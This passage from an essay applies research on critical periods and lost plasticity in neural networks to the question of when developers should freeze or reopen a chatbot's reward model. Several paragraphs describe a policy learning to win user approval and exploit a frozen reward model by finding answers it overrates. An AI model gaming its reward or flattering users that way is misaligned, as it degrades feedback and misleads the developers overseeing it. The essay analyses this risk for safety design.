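Blocking pathway B for the first 150 epochs led pathway A to learn everything. A's connections had grown stronger during the block, which gave it a head start, and the more A learned, the less error was left for B to learn from. Blocking B in the middle of training affected only the features the network had not yet learned. Blocking it from epoch 750 to 900 made almost no difference because both pathways had already learned their share. The effect was stronger in deeper networks, and it appeared without anything like the chemical changes that end the critical period in animals.

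A reward model could have the same problem. If the length of an answer explains most of the early labels, little error will remain from which the reward model can learn about accuracy. In a second experiment, Kleinman and colleagues found that training on one task could harm later performance on another if unreliable features from the first task explained the new data well enough. The harm also depended on how long training on the first task lasted.

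A developer would therefore want to know when a network's critical period occurs. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier studies placed these periods early in training but did not determine exactly when they occur, and it proposes a way to identify the epoch.

### Losing plasticity is different from stopping

Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2023) found that this loss can be severe in networks trained on thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row. Its remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few selected parts of the network while ordinary training continues. A version of this work appeared in *Nature* in 2024.

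Losing plasticity would be a poor substitute for closing a reward model on purpose. A network that has lost plasticity still changes with every update, so its scores can drift, and it may be slow to learn corrections from its developer. Deliberate closure keeps every score the same, and the developer can end it by turning learning back on. But if the model has already lost plasticity when the developer closes it, reopening it may not help much unless the developer also resets part of it or returns to an earlier version.

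Richard Sutton, a coauthor of *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, and his former student Khurram Javed think learning should never stop. They argue in a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can only approximate it and must keep updating its approximations. Sutton says that learning is "not a special phase" and that networks' tendency to forget old skills as they learn new ones is "totally curable".

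Their argument is strongest for knowledge about the world, which Byrnes also thinks a useful AGI must keep acquiring. He would stop only the updates to its values. Knowledge and values are harder to separate in a reward model. To score computer code, for example, a reward model needs information about which methods are secure, and that information goes out of date even if everyone still wants secure code. Freezing the reward model's values would therefore freeze this information too.

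### Where the comparison with animals fails

Most of the cues that calibrate an animal's drives come from sources that aren't trying to distort them. Conflicts of interest between parents and offspring can create exceptions, but Frankenhuis and colleagues set those conflicts aside. In the models by Walasek and colleagues, cues are wrong only by chance, and evolution has already adapted the animal to how often that happens. A chatbot's users, by contrast, judge answers from a policy trained to win their approval. As the policy gets better at this, their feedback may become less reliable, and the developer may not know by how much.

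This makes the case for closing a reward model stronger than the evolutionary models suggest, but it also makes closing it more dangerous. A policy in training keeps finding answers that a closed reward model overrates, whereas light doesn't adapt to exploit weaknesses in a cat's visual cortex. Evolution also had many generations to adjust the timing of an animal's critical periods, while a developer may have only a few releases to work out when to close a reward model.

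Reopening the critical period in an animal's visual cortex takes enzymes, drugs or a stay in the dark, and works only partly, whereas a developer can resume training a reward model by changing a setting. If the new feedback makes the model worse, the developer can restore a saved version. They can also keep the frozen version in use while a copy learns from live feedback, and have people review the answers on which the two disagree. Repeating the early training with different labelers would show how much the result depended on what the reward model happened to learn first.

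The ability to undo early learning can be useful even if preferences never change. In *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025) simulated animals that could dismantle what they had built. Each animal's environment stayed the same throughout its life, but this ability still often evolved because animals that were uncertain at first sometimes developed in the wrong direction. When animals began with a good idea of which environment was more likely, dismantling was most common with moderately reliable cues, which were good enough to act on but still misled some animals. In the drift example, reopening the reward model to trusted labelers every 50 steps would keep its error below about 0.6, if each session returned the error to its starting level.

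Easy reopening also weakens the protection that closure should give. If users complain or engagement falls, a company can quickly let live feedback back in. Biology limits reopening in animals, but a reward model would need a rule about who may reopen it and with which labels.

A critical period also preserves early errors. If the supervised labels had a bias a, freezing would outperform continual updating for only about (b² − a²) / Q steps. With a = 0.6 and the other numbers unchanged, that is 64 steps instead of 100, and if a is as large as the later bias b, freezing has no advantage. Hired labelers can share users' preference for agreement, so a isn't guaranteed to be small.

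Freezing a reward model once its labels look consistent could still preserve a mistake. Frankenhuis and Walasek expect animals with consistent experiences to become certain sooner and lose their plasticity earlier. Labelers who all make the same mistake also produce consistent labels, so the model could be frozen early, before the mistake is corrected.
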